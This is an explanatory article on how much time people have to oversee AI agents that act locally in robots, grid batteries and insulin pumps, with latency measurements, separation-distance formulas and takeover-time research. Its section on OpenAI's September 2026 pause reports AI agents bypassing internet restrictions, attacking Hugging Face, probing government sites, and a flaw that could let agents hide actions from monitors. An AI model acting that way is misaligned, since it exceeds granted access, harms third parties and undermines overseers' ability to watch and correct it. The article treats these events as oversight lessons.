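# Human oversight of AI agents that act locally in real time: robots, power grids and medical devices

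## What an edge agent is and how its oversight differs

An edge agent is an AI system that senses, decides and acts on or beside the equipment it controls, without needing a central server for each decision. "Edge" is a networking term for the outer part of a computer network, where the cameras, machines and instruments sit, away from the central data centres. Examples include a warehouse robot that chooses its grip from its own camera images, a controller that measures voltage and frequency on site to decide when a grid battery charges, and an insulin pump that sets doses from a glucose sensor on the patient's body. Each carries out its decisions through an actuator, the part that acts on the world, such as a motor, a power switch or a drug pump.

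Industrial equipment of this kind belongs to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. Automation in OT is decades old, and much of it follows rules that engineers wrote. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, covers newer automation that learns from data. It describes AI agents as software that can process data, make decisions and start actions by itself, and warns that the reasoning behind a model's output may be hard to understand. An operator who cannot tell why a controller opened a valve will also struggle to predict whether it will do so again.

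Human oversight of such a system takes two forms. With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Both forms take time, and whether there is enough depends on two intervals. Latency is the delay between an event and the system's response. Time to harm is the interval between a wrong decision and the injury or damage it causes if nobody intervenes. If the time to harm is shorter than the time a person needs to notice and react, even an alert observer cannot prevent the harm.

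### One decision, by two routes

Suppose a robot arm lifts parcels from a conveyor belt onto a pallet. Its camera shows a parcel lying at an odd angle beside a worker's glove, which may have a hand in it. The system must decide whether to grip the parcel, and from which side.

In a cloud-based version, the camera sends its image to a computer on the site, which forwards it over the internet to the company that runs the AI model. The company's server checks the customer's account and passes the image to the model, which proposes an action, such as gripping the parcel from above. The proposal returns over the internet to the site computer, which translates it into a movement, and the arm's controller drives the motors.

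This route has several places where someone other than the machine can see, delay or block the decision:

- The site computer can hold the outgoing image or the incoming proposal and show it to an operator, who approves or rejects it.
- The model company can record both, refuse the request, or withdraw the model from every customer at once.
- A central monitor can follow the whole exchange. IT Brief New Zealand reported on such a monitor at OpenAI: it tracks the direction of an entire session, where an earlier design judged single actions, and it can pause the session if the model appears to be bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary.

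All of these checkpoints exist because the decision passes through a computer that somebody else controls. Using them takes time, which is tolerable in this example because the parcel can lie on the belt for a few more seconds. Even here, the last step is local, and the arm moves without any further check by the model company once the site computer has accepted the proposal.

In the edge version, the camera feeds a computer in the base of the arm, a model on that computer selects the grip, and the controller drives the motors. No data leaves the machine before the arm moves. A central monitor may receive a log afterwards if the connection works. A worker beside the belt can see the arm and press its stop button if there is time, but any other check has to be built into the device beforehand.

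Engineers build those checks in advance. They set operating limits, the range of states and commands within which the agent may act by itself, such as a maximum speed, a maximum force or a zone the arm may not enter. They can add runtime assurance, which checks an untrusted controller while it runs and overrides it before it leaves a safe region. They also fit safety functions, which are functions whose failure would immediately raise the risk of harm, such as stopping the robot when a person comes near. A separate engineering discipline, functional safety, deals with making these functions work reliably when needed. In the edge version, people mostly judge beforehand which grips the arm may attempt and how close to a hand, instead of judging a particular grip on a parcel beside a glove, as a person can in the cloud version.

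### Three layers with different clocks

"Edge AI" loosely covers three kinds of work that run at different speeds. Fast control keeps a machine stable from one millisecond to the next, for example by balancing a robot, holding a grip force steady or regulating the current in a power converter. On-device planning chooses the next action over tenths of a second to seconds. Supervision runs over minutes and consists of checking progress, handling alarms, changing goals and deciding whether the machine should continue.

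A recent humanoid robot shows the layers clearly, because its developer built a separate model for each speed. The robotics company Figure announced the system in early 2026, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* sets out its three parts:

- System 2 interprets scenes, understands spoken or written instructions and puts behaviours in order. Figure writes only that it "reasons slowly". For the first Helix, of February 2025, Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, an entry in a catalogue of AI models, gives about 7 to 9 cycles a second for the equivalent part, a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and text together). That is one new result every 110 to 140 milliseconds or so. The rate in Helix 02 may differ.
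- System 1 turns camera images, touch and the sensed position of the limbs into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second, or once every 5 milliseconds.
- System 0 handles balance and contact, and issues commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second.

These update rates are the developer's own figures. From a rate of 200 a second, an overseer can tell how often a new target arrives, but not how old the camera image behind that target is or how long the arm takes to stop. Both matter more for safety than the update rate.

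Still, the rates are enough to show what a person could approve. In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes with, according to the company, no human intervention. It took 61 separate actions, or about one every four seconds. At the stated rates, System 1 would have produced about 48,000 sets of joint targets in that time, and System 0 about 240,000 sets of actuator commands. A supervisor could approve the whole task, or the few actions that involve something fragile or somebody nearby. Approving all 61 actions would be tedious and would slow the robot badly, and nobody could approve every set of actuator commands. For a machine like this, "human in the loop" can only refer to tasks and actions, and anyone who claims it for the whole robot should say which of its layers they mean.

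The design also limits what a reviewer can read. A person gives System 2 an instruction in plain words, such as to carry the bowls to the counter, but System 2 passes its goals to System 1 as latents, which are lists of numbers internal to the model that a reviewer can't read as text. System 0, the lowest layer, is a neural network with 10 million parameters that Figure trained entirely in simulation. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, which engineers could in principle read and reason about branch by branch. To check the network, they have to rely much more on testing its behaviour. So far, the evidence that it behaves well consists of the company's own videos of successful runs, which give little indication of how often it fails.

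Google DeepMind has split the work in a similar way. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one model that plans tasks lasting several minutes and involving hundreds of decisions, and a separate model that converts vision and language into motor control. Google offers the planner through its hosted developer services, and it has made an on-device version of the motor model for robots that must work without network latency or an internet connection. A robot builder could therefore leave planning in the cloud and run motor control on the robot, in which case only the planning would pass through the central checkpoints described above.

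The planner can ask a person for help or stop the robot, and the two differ greatly in how quickly it must act. Google tests whether the planner asks for help when it is uncertain, and a robot that asks before starting a task can stand still until it gets an answer. The planner can also bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, but that person keeps walking while the model detects them. A builder should use measured delays in the particular machine to judge whether the model is fast enough, rather than assume it is from the feature's description.

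Other equipment has the same layers with different timings. In a grid battery, electronics regulate current within milliseconds, a local planner chooses when to charge, and control room staff monitor many sites. Blood glucose changes over minutes, so an insulin pump doesn't need a millisecond dosing loop, and a patient may have time to notice a strange dose and cancel the rest. An agent that runs entirely at the edge can still leave a person time to act if the physical process it controls is slow enough.

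Sales language tends to blur this distinction. In Federal News Network's *Milliseconds matter*, Jennifer Robinson, an adviser at the software vendor SAS, promotes the "agentic edge", arguing that government decisions sometimes have to be made within milliseconds. Most of her examples are much slower: cameras that detect forest smoke and alert responders, pipelines that track their own wear and schedule inspections, and aircraft sensors that pick up early signs of mechanical trouble. Local processing is useful for all of these, particularly when the network is down, but a person has days to object to an inspection schedule. Only a few of the examples, such as an automatic shutoff when sensors detect pollution, involve an actuator. To judge the oversight of a "real-time" agent, a reviewer first needs to know which actuator it moves and how soon its own measurements feed back into its next command.

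### The Purdue levels

Industrial engineers already have a map for part of this question. The Purdue Model arranges the devices and networks of a plant in levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the business offices at the top. CISA and its partners used it in December 2025 to show where AI now appears, or could appear, in critical infrastructure:

- **Level 0, field devices.** Sensors and actuators. The agencies list them as a source of data for training models and for spotting deviations.
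- **Level 1, local controllers.** These include programmable logic controllers, the small rugged computers that regulate a single process or production line. Some of them now run lightweight, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help to maintain a known safe state.
- **Level 2, local supervision.** Control systems and operator screens for one process or line. Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operators.
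- **Level 3, site-wide supervision.** Systems that manage production across a site, and the databases, called historians, that store its measurements. Models predict maintenance needs and give operators recommendations.
- **Levels 4 and 5, business networks.** Language models and AI agents help with workflows and analyse data from the plant.

The agencies say that predictive models typically work at Levels 0 to 3, and large language models at Levels 4 and 5, potentially on data the plant has exported. A predictive model here takes in measurements and outputs a class, such as "bearing likely to fail", or a number. A language model takes in and produces text, and its makers usually build in some randomness, so the same input may produce different outputs.

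The list contains surprisingly little AI that moves anything. Models come closest to the actuators at Level 1, where their tasks are narrow. At Levels 2 and 3, they typically produce an alert or a recommendation, which a person acts on or ignores. Many agents that vendors call real-time belong to this group. They read live data and may run on a computer a metre from the machine, but a conventional controller runs the millisecond control loop. Keeping a human in the loop is quite practical for these agents, and the main worry is that the person will accept the advice without checking it.

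The map has limits. "Typically" describes current practice, and the guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't prevent a plant from connecting a language model to a controller. The agencies do advise caution about that, and about any active AI control without a human in the loop. The Purdue levels sort equipment by function, and no level has a fixed speed. Humanoid robots also span several levels. Helix 02 has a part that understands language and a part that commands motors in the same machine, so it lacks the split between business networks and the factory floor that keeps most language models away from actuators.

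An agent can also look local when it is cloud-based. Some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function, according to the same guidance. Such a controller can be attached to the pump it regulates while its decisions are computed in a vendor's data centre. The controller's owner needs to plan for connection failures.

### Cloud and edge compared

Engineers have good reasons for moving decisions to the edge, and the most obvious is independence from the network. OpenAI described in one incident report about 30 minutes during which requests to several of its cloud models slowed down or failed because of a fault in the automated systems that assign computing capacity. A person drafting a letter can wait half an hour, but a robot arm holding a crate above a walkway can't, and neither can a patient whose pump has lost the software that sets the dose.

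Local processing also makes timing more predictable. An engineer can measure and design around the delays of a fixed processor that handles one machine's data, whereas a request over the public internet competes with other traffic and has no guaranteed maximum delay. Even so, CISA and its partners caution that AI systems may miss the strict timing requirements of OT, which matters most when the AI takes an active part in control. Sensor data can also stay on site, which is useful for a hospital or for a factory that regards its process as a trade secret.

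The table sets these gains beside what happens to oversight.

| | Cloud-based agent | Edge agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Human oversight** | A person or a central monitor can hold a proposed action before it reaches the machine. One team can cover many sites. | A person can approve tasks and goals in advance, or stop the machine on the spot. Single motor commands pass unseen. |
| **Auditability** | The operator of the service can record every request and answer centrally, as they happen. | The device has to keep its own record in limited storage and send it later. Sensor data that nobody chose to save is lost. |
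| **Fail-safe design** | A lost connection takes the agent away, and the local equipment must cope without it. | The agent carries on without a connection, including when it is wrong. Protection has to be in the device. |
| **Chance to intervene before harm** | Good if the action can wait for the network and a person. The network delay itself rules out fast control. | Depends on the time to harm. In fast motion only automatic protection acts soon enough; in a slow process a person nearby may. |

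The cloud design's advantage in the first two rows is somewhat smaller than it seems, because a central log contains what the model proposed, while only the on-site equipment's records show what the arm then did and what it hit. Both designs also share a difficulty that is not visible in the third row. They need a safe state, a condition in which the equipment poses no unacceptable risk, and that state is not always "off". They also need a fallback mode, the simpler behaviour a device adopts after a fault, a stop order or a lost connection.

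In the last row, the edge agent can be the safer of the two. If a worker reaches towards a moving gripper, a local scanner that cuts the speed protects them better than any number of reviewers in a data centre could. But the owner loses the ability to examine a particular decision remotely and refuse it. The agencies' warning that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them, made about AI that directly influences control, applies fully here.

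### What central control allows: OpenAI's pause of September 2026

An operator has a lot of control over AI models that run in the cloud on its own servers. OpenAI used this control after an AI agent in one of its training runs got around the company's restrictions on internet access on 20 September 2026. It stopped that run, then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, in the words of the company's report as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting it operate other software, for instance by executing code or searching the web.

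It was the second such halt in three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026); the first followed a cyberattack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI used the September pause to tighten network restrictions and to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. It restarted training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as having resumed reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and "internal inference". That wording suggests the pause affected the company's own research more than its customers.

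OpenAI could take this step alone. The models ran on computers it controlled, so one decision applied to every copy that mattered, and customers didn't have to install anything or agree to it. Halting a training run also doesn't injure anyone. The company lost time and money, and it resumed the work once it was satisfied with the repairs.

Even so, central control was slow compared with a machine. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described OpenAI's new procedure. Monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The September run did not stop automatically as it should have, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. According to Business Standard, staff stopped it by hand about two and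 a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. A robot controller running at 1,000 cycles a second would issue about nine million sets of commands in that time.

The monitoring also requires extra computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives an estimate of 20% on top of what the monitored models use, which a data centre can supply more easily than a battery-powered robot can. Central monitoring can also miss actions. The Straits Times reported that the research groups METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

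Suppose that the maker of ten thousand delivery robots discovers a dangerous fault in its motion model and wants to do what OpenAI did. The model runs on hardware that customers own. Some robots are offline in basements or lifts and will keep using the faulty model until they reconnect and receive the order. Others receive it halfway across a road. The maker has to know what each robot will do when it receives the order, because stopping is a physical action. The same is true in other machines. An arm that loses power may drop its load, a large battery that disconnects may deepen a shortage on the grid, and an insulin pump that shuts down withholds treatment.

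Some robots take their plans from a hosted model but control their movements locally. If the company behind the model pauses it, all these robots lose their planner at once, while their local controllers keep running at full speed with the last goal they received. The fallback mode each robot's builder chose determines whether it then stands still in a corridor or keeps pushing a trolley towards the stairs.

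## Working out how much time there is to intervene

To prevent a particular injury or piece of damage, a person needs five things to happen in time. Somebody or something must detect that the agent has gone wrong, the news must reach the person, the person must decide, the actuator must carry out the correction, and the equipment must physically stop. As a test:

detection + transmission + human decision + actuation + physical stopping < time to harm

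The time available to intervene and the time needed to do so are both measured from the moment the agent makes the wrong decision. An error in a robot arm's motion plan is invisible until the arm moves, so detection time includes the wait for that movement. If the person is elsewhere, transmission time includes both sending the alarm to them and sending the stop command back. An automatic protective device must also act within the available time, but it doesn't wait for a human decision and is usually close to the machine.

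### Measuring each delay

An engineer should measure the five terms on the actual machine, because data sheets usually cover only some of them.

- Detection ends when an alarm sounds or a display changes. The engineer can stage a fault, for example by pushing a dummy hand into the robot's path, and film the dummy and the display with one high-speed camera, which avoids comparing two clocks. The result should include image processing and any rule that waits for several matching readings before raising an alarm.
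- For transmission, the engineer sends time-stamped test messages over the real network for several days, including the busiest hours and the places with the weakest signal. Timing the round trip captures both directions.
- Human decision runs from the alarm to the completed press of a button. The people tested should be those who will do the job, busy with their ordinary work and unaware of when the fault will come.
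- Actuation runs from the arrival of the command to its first physical effect, such as a brake closing or a switch opening.
- Physical stopping takes longest with the heaviest load, the highest speed and the arm at full stretch, so the engineer should test that combination.

A trial of the whole chain then shows whether anything is missing. *CALM* (2026) tested how close people let a robot come. Participants pressed a mouse button when they wanted the approaching robot to stop, and the experimenters analysed only the distance left after it had fully stopped. Measuring at the button press would have overstated that distance, because the robot kept moving while the stop command took effect and while it braked.

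The test shouldn't use the average delay, because people get hurt in the slow cases. Suppose a stop takes 0.4 seconds on average and harm follows after 0.5 seconds, but one stop in a hundred takes 0.8 seconds. If the machine needs 200 stops a day, about two of them will come too late. Delays at different steps also tend to increase together. An overloaded computer may be late in detecting a person and late again in passing on the command to stop, so the engineer can't assume that a fast step will make up for a slow one.

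For parts with a guaranteed maximum delay, such as a safety controller with a fixed cycle, the engineer can use that maximum. The public internet and people have no guaranteed maximum, so the engineer has to choose a percentile of their delays, write it down, and provide automatic protection for longer delays.

### A robot arm: turning time into distance

Robot engineers use a version of this test that gives a distance. In speed and separation monitoring, a sensor tracks people near a robot arm, which slows or stops before anyone comes too close. The calculation comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share space with people, and is now in a binding annex of the 2025 robot standard, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026).

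Suppose a worker walks straight towards an arm that is moving straight towards the worker. The arm needs a reaction time, Tr, before it begins to brake, and a stopping time, Ts, to come to rest. The worker keeps walking throughout and covers vh(Tr + Ts). The arm continues at its original speed during the reaction time and covers vr·Tr, then covers a further distance Ss while braking. Adding two margins gives the smallest gap at which the arm can still stop in time:

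S = vh(Tr + Ts) + vr·Tr + Ss + C + Z

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set out the terms as the specification defines them, with the uncertainty Z as two separate terms:

- S is the protective separation distance.
- vh is the speed of the person towards the robot. Engineers use 1.6 metres per second if nothing measures it.
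- Tr is the reaction time of the whole system. It covers detection, transmission, any decision and actuation.
- Ts is the time from the start of braking to standstill.
- vr is the speed of the robot towards the person.
- Ss is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
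- Z is the uncertainty about where the person and the robot are.

Suppose a robot arm moves at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and another 0.3 s to stop, and travels 0.15 m while braking. C and Z together add 0.2 m. A worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m in those 0.4 s, and the arm moves 0.10 m before it starts to brake, so S is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m. A scanner and an ordinary factory layout can provide that separation.

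Now suppose a remote person has to press the stop, which adds one second to the reaction time. The worker covers 2.24 m, the arm covers 1.10 m before braking, and S rises to 3.69 m. Each further second adds 2.6 m, the distance the worker and the arm together cover in that time. Halving the arm's speed would reduce that only to 2.1 m, because most of it comes from the worker's walking.

Published examples can greatly understate the distance needed between a person and a robot because they omit parts of the calculation. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a separation distance of 0.236 m for a UR10e, a common collaborative arm, moving at 5 m/s with a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and a stopping time of 100 milliseconds. The survey states that this figure excludes the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about the person's position. The reaction time covers only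 two cycles of the arm's control loop, which leaves no time for a sensor to process an image. A camera system that needed 100 milliseconds for that would add 0.66 m. The stopping time and stopping distance are also hard to reconcile. An arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s to zero in 100 milliseconds travels 0.25 m, but the example allows only 0.05 m. An engineer who copied these numbers would place people far too close to the arm.

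Breaking the reaction time into parts makes some of these errors easier to avoid. The formula in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm* has separate terms for sensor delay and control-system delay. For the braking phase, it uses half the robot's speed, which corresponds to constant deceleration.

A builder may calculate S once from worst-case values, or continuously from the current speeds of the arm and the person. The fixed value is simpler to check but reduces output. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, builders typically set one constant robot speed for the most restrictive collision possible at that workplace, which lengthens the work cycle.

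### How quickly people respond

It is optimistic to assume that the remote person can respond in one second. The largest body of evidence on how fast people take control from a machine comes from automated driving, where a car signals its driver to take over or meets a hazard it cannot handle.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Nearly all used driving simulators. The participants rode with their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, many of them reading, watching a film or doing another task, until an alert or a hazard appeared. Take-over time ran from that moment until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Across 520 experimental conditions, the mean take-over times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

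Much of that range comes from the situation. In one experiment, people braked 0.87 seconds on average after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. In another, drivers with a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds, probably because they were in no hurry. Comparisons within the same study show more clearly what makes a difference:

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
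| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and without a task | 1.19 s longer |
| Visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 s longer |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Sound alert, compared with a visual alert alone | 1.41 s shorter |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound alerts each come from five or fewer studies. Estimates of how much an alert shortens the response also differ. Zhang and colleagues found an average reduction of 0.58 seconds, whereas *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, puts the reduction at 64.7%. A designer should therefore test the alert on the actual equipment before relying on it to save a particular number of seconds.

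Zhang's average of 2.72 seconds has a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but this measures variation between the averages of different experiments. Variation between individual drivers matters more for safety. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and lists averages and standard deviations for many conditions. Young drivers who were reading in a low-urgency situation took an average of 3.61 seconds to make their first deliberate steering or braking input, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. Older drivers took 4.33 seconds, with a similar spread, but another experiment found no significant difference by age.

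If the young readers' times follow a log-normal curve, a common choice for reaction times, about one driver in twenty would need more than 7 seconds and one in a hundred would need nearly 10. Researchers commonly give distracted drivers 7 seconds, which some of the studies Liang and colleagues reviewed found too short. Drivers also need time to slow the car after they first touch the brake.

Liang and colleagues propose a time budget equal to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer for what the driver does next. In the studies they compared, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. More time is not always better, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

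The driving figures are probably optimistic for somebody who supervises a dozen robots from another building. A driver sits inside the one machine that needs attention, with the controls within reach, while the remote supervisor first has to work out which robot has the problem and what surrounds it. A trained operator who expects trouble with one particular arm could do better than the driving figures. If we use Zhang's average of 2.72 seconds instead of one second in the robot example, the separation distance becomes 8.16 m.

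Studies with robots are much smaller. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), five participants showed a facial reaction an average of 0.02 seconds before the coded start of an error. The standard deviation was 2.21 seconds, so individual reactions often came seconds early or late. A facial reaction also doesn't stop a robot by itself, and the algorithm meant to recognise these reactions detected errors with a delay of 5.98 seconds.

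Operators can also have doubts when pressing a stop button. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes workshops in which dancers moved alongside robot arms while other people held emergency stop buttons. In one incident, an operator already had her hand over the button and her eyes on the robot. She pressed it when the arm came close to a dancer's thigh, then feared that she hadn't pressed it properly. She had also worried about interrupting a dancer who was enjoying the session. This is only one incident, but it is a reason to let operators practise with the real button and to tell them plainly that an unnecessary stop is acceptable.

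### How long the robot's model takes

The machine also has delays. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, timed 18 openly available models of this kind on two compact computers suited to robots, Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor and AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395. Every model received the same two camera images, robot position and instruction from a simulated task.

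The median time for one call to a model ranged from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds on the Jetson, and from 114 milliseconds to 17.9 seconds on the AMD computer. Model size explained at most 15% of this variation, so a buyer can't infer the delay from the parameter count on a data sheet. How a model produces movements mattered much more. The slowest model, VLA-0, writes its movements as a string of 208 tokens (small units of text), one after another, which took up 99% of its time.

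Some calls also take much longer than the median. OpenVLA-OFT had a median of 250 milliseconds on the Jetson, but one call in twenty took more than 360. For one version of a model called MolmoAct2, the time depended so much on the image that the spread across 24 frames of a single task was 122% of the median. Each test in the benchmark timed at most 100 calls after a warm-up. A robot that calls its model twice a second makes 57,600 calls in an eight-hour shift, so a builder who wants to know the worst delay needs a far longer test, on a hot computer that is also running the robot's other software.

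Faster software can help a great deal. Xu and colleagues cut the running time of π0.5, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, from 318 to 44 milliseconds on the Jetson by using a lighter version of the task, specialised software and less precise numbers. But one step, compiling the model into a faster program, sometimes changed the movements. Two runs of the compiled model could differ on whether to open or close the gripper. Anyone who speeds up a model should therefore repeat the behavioural tests as well as the timing tests.

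Calculated speeds also deserve some suspicion. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) gives 19 results a second, or about 53 milliseconds each, for the related model π0 on the same Jetson. Xu and colleagues classify that study as an analytical model, meaning its figures are calculated, not measured. They measured 405 milliseconds for π0.5 with its ordinary software and full task. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the calculated figure is much closer to what heavily optimised software achieves than to what a builder gets from a standard installation.

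A written explanation from the model arrives later than its action. In *LiteVLA-H* (2026), a drone model on an older Jetson computer needed 50.65 milliseconds to produce one guidance command and about 150 to 165 milliseconds to produce one to three sentences about the scene. The designers generate the sentences in a slower background service. By the time a supervisor reads them, the model has already issued several more commands.

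All of the benchmark's times start when the image is in the computer's memory and stop when a set of movements is in the same memory. They leave out the delays in the camera and motor controller, the time the arm takes to brake and, if the model runs on a server elsewhere, the network delay.

### Action chunks

A slow model can still move a robot arm smoothly if it plans several movements at once, in a sequence called an action chunk. The model observes the scene, plans perhaps 8 to 50 small movements, and observes again only after the robot has carried out some or all of them. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) use "prediction horizon" for the number of movements in the plan and "execution horizon" for the number the robot carries out before switching to a new plan. A long execution horizon makes the robot less responsive to anything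 new, but a short one can make its movements jerky, because successive plans may take different routes around the same obstacle.

This matters for the time test because a person may step into view just after the model has looked. In the simplest arrangement, the robot finishes its chunk, looks again and waits for the next plan. A change in the scene may then have to wait for one call to the model, a full chunk of movement and a second call before it affects what the robot does. For an execution horizon of s movements lasting Δt each, and a call time of L, the longest wait is:

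s·Δt + 2L

The table applies this to some of the Jetson measurements. The number of movements for each model is the one its developers use in the simulated task, where the robot makes 20 movements a second.

| Model | Median time per call | Movements per call | Duration of the movements | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.12 s | 8 | 0.4 s | 0.6 s |
| X-VLA | 0.08 s | 30 | 1.5 s | 1.7 s |
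| pi0-FAST | 0.99 s | 10 | 0.5 s | 2.5 s |
| π0.5 | 0.41 s | 50 | 2.5 s | 3.3 s |
| MolmoAct2-Think | 4.46 s | 10 | 0.5 s | 9.4 s |
| VLA-0 | 6.29 s | 1 | 0.05 s | 12.6 s |

X-VLA is the fastest model per call, but it takes more than twice as long as GR00T N1.7 to respond to a change because it commits to more movements at a time. A person at walking speed could cover more than 5 m before π0.5 responded to them. The benchmark still counts π0.5 as keeping up with control, because it produces movements faster than the robot uses them. These delays are calculated from median times, so the real maximum is longer. A builder can shorten them by having the robot carry out fewer movements from each chunk.

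Many developers remove the pauses between chunks by starting the next call while the robot is still moving. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) compares this asynchronous execution with synchronous execution, in which the robot stands idle or repeats its last movement until the new plan is ready. With asynchronous execution, the robot continues with the old plan, so the movements during the delay are already committed. The longest wait falls to s·Δt + L, because one call overlaps with the movement. Black and colleagues developed a way to join the new plan smoothly to those committed movements, and used it to light a match with delays of more than 300 milliseconds.

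Smooth movement can mislead an observer about how current a robot's information is. In *CT-VAM* (2026), a call took 200.60 milliseconds on a small Jetson computer, but only 0.60 milliseconds of that held up the robot, which ran at close to 20 movements a second. An observer would see no hesitation, but the information behind each new plan was at least 200 milliseconds old when the robot began to use it.

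A stop command also has to bypass the chunk. If a supervisor's "stop" goes to the model as a new instruction, it may wait as long as any other change in the scene. If it goes directly to the motor controller, the controller can halt the robot before it finishes the remaining movements. For the same reason, a builder should use a separate sensor with a short, known delay to detect people, rather than rely on the model to notice them.

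### A power grid

Most large generators on a power grid rotate in step with its frequency, which is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and much of the world. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the missing energy comes from the rotating machines, and they slow down. The frequency falls at this rate:

df/dt = ΔP·f0/(2H)

ΔP is the power deficit as a fraction of the system's rating, and f0 is the normal frequency. H is the inertia constant, which is the number of seconds the energy stored in the rotating machines could supply the system's full rated output. The 2 appears because the stored energy depends on the square of the speed, so a 1% loss of speed releases about 2% of the energy.

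With a 5% power deficit at 50 Hz and an inertia constant H of 4 seconds, the frequency falls at 0.05 × 50 / 8, or about 0.31 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it reaches 49 Hz in about 3.2 seconds, and automatic relays in continental Europe begin to disconnect customers. Wind and solar plants connect through power electronics and usually add no rotating mass that would slow the fall, so H can be lower where they replace conventional generators. With H of 2 seconds, the same fall takes 1.6 seconds.

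A single home battery can't cause a 5% deficit. On a large grid rated at 40 gigawatts, 5% is 2 gigawatts, the output of 400,000 batteries of 5 kilowatts each. On an island grid rated at 100 megawatts, a thousand of these batteries would be enough. If the batteries all run the same model and it misclassifies a disturbance, they could switch off together.

No control room operator could intervene in time. An alerted driver takes 2.72 seconds on average to make a first input. An operator who reacted as quickly, and knew at once what to do, would have half a second left for detection, transmission and the batteries' response. Real grids depend on generators and batteries that respond automatically within seconds, so people have to decide in advance how each battery may respond to a change in frequency.

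The agent controlling the same battery also makes slow decisions. It may plan the next day's charging hours ahead, which gives an operator time to review the plan. If many batteries charge at once and a local transformer starts to overheat, the operator may have anything from minutes to hours to interrupt the charging.

### Insulin delivery

An automated insulin system controls a much slower process. Many glucose sensors provide a reading every five minutes. Rapid-acting insulin delivered under the skin begins to lower blood glucose after roughly 15 minutes, has its strongest effect after one to two hours, and continues to act for several hours. These times vary with the patient, the insulin product and where on the body it is delivered.

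Suppose an insulin pump gives a dose that is far too large. The patient could notice the dose on the display straight away. If the warning depends on falling glucose, detection may take half an hour. The insulin needs time to act, and the sensor lags behind the blood because it measures the fluid under the skin. A better-designed alert can therefore gain far more time than a faster processor could.

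The physical process is harder to stop here than in the other two examples. A patient can suspend the pump in seconds, but the insulin already under the skin keeps working. The remedy is to eat or drink sugar, which takes around 15 minutes to work. Even if detection takes half an hour, an alert patient would usually have time to act before the insulin's effect peaks.

Somebody has to be paying attention to intervene. A system that takes a reading every five minutes can change the dose up to 288 times a day. Checking each change for ten seconds would take the patient 48 minutes a day, and about 96 of the checks would fall within eight hours of sleep. Patients can't live like that, and staying attentive over long periods is hard in any case. For most doses, the patient has enough time to intervene but is doing something else, such as working, driving or sleeping.

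### Sorting the decisions

With these figures, an overseer can sort an agent's decisions into those a person can approve, those a person can interrupt, and those people can only constrain beforehand. Sorting each decision separately is best, because one device usually makes decisions of all three kinds.

1. List the decisions, from whole tasks down to individual commands to the actuator. Include the length of any action chunk.
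2. For each decision, write down the worst plausible harm and the shortest time in which it could follow.
3. Check whether the action can wait. If the equipment can stay in a safe state until somebody answers, and no harm follows if nobody does, a person can approve it. Where the scene may change during the wait, the agent must look again before it acts.
4. If the action can't wait, add up the worst delays for the person who will actually be on duty. If the total is shorter than the time to harm, with a margin for slow responders, the person can interrupt it.
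5. If the total is longer, people can only constrain the decision beforehand, through operating limits and automatic protection.
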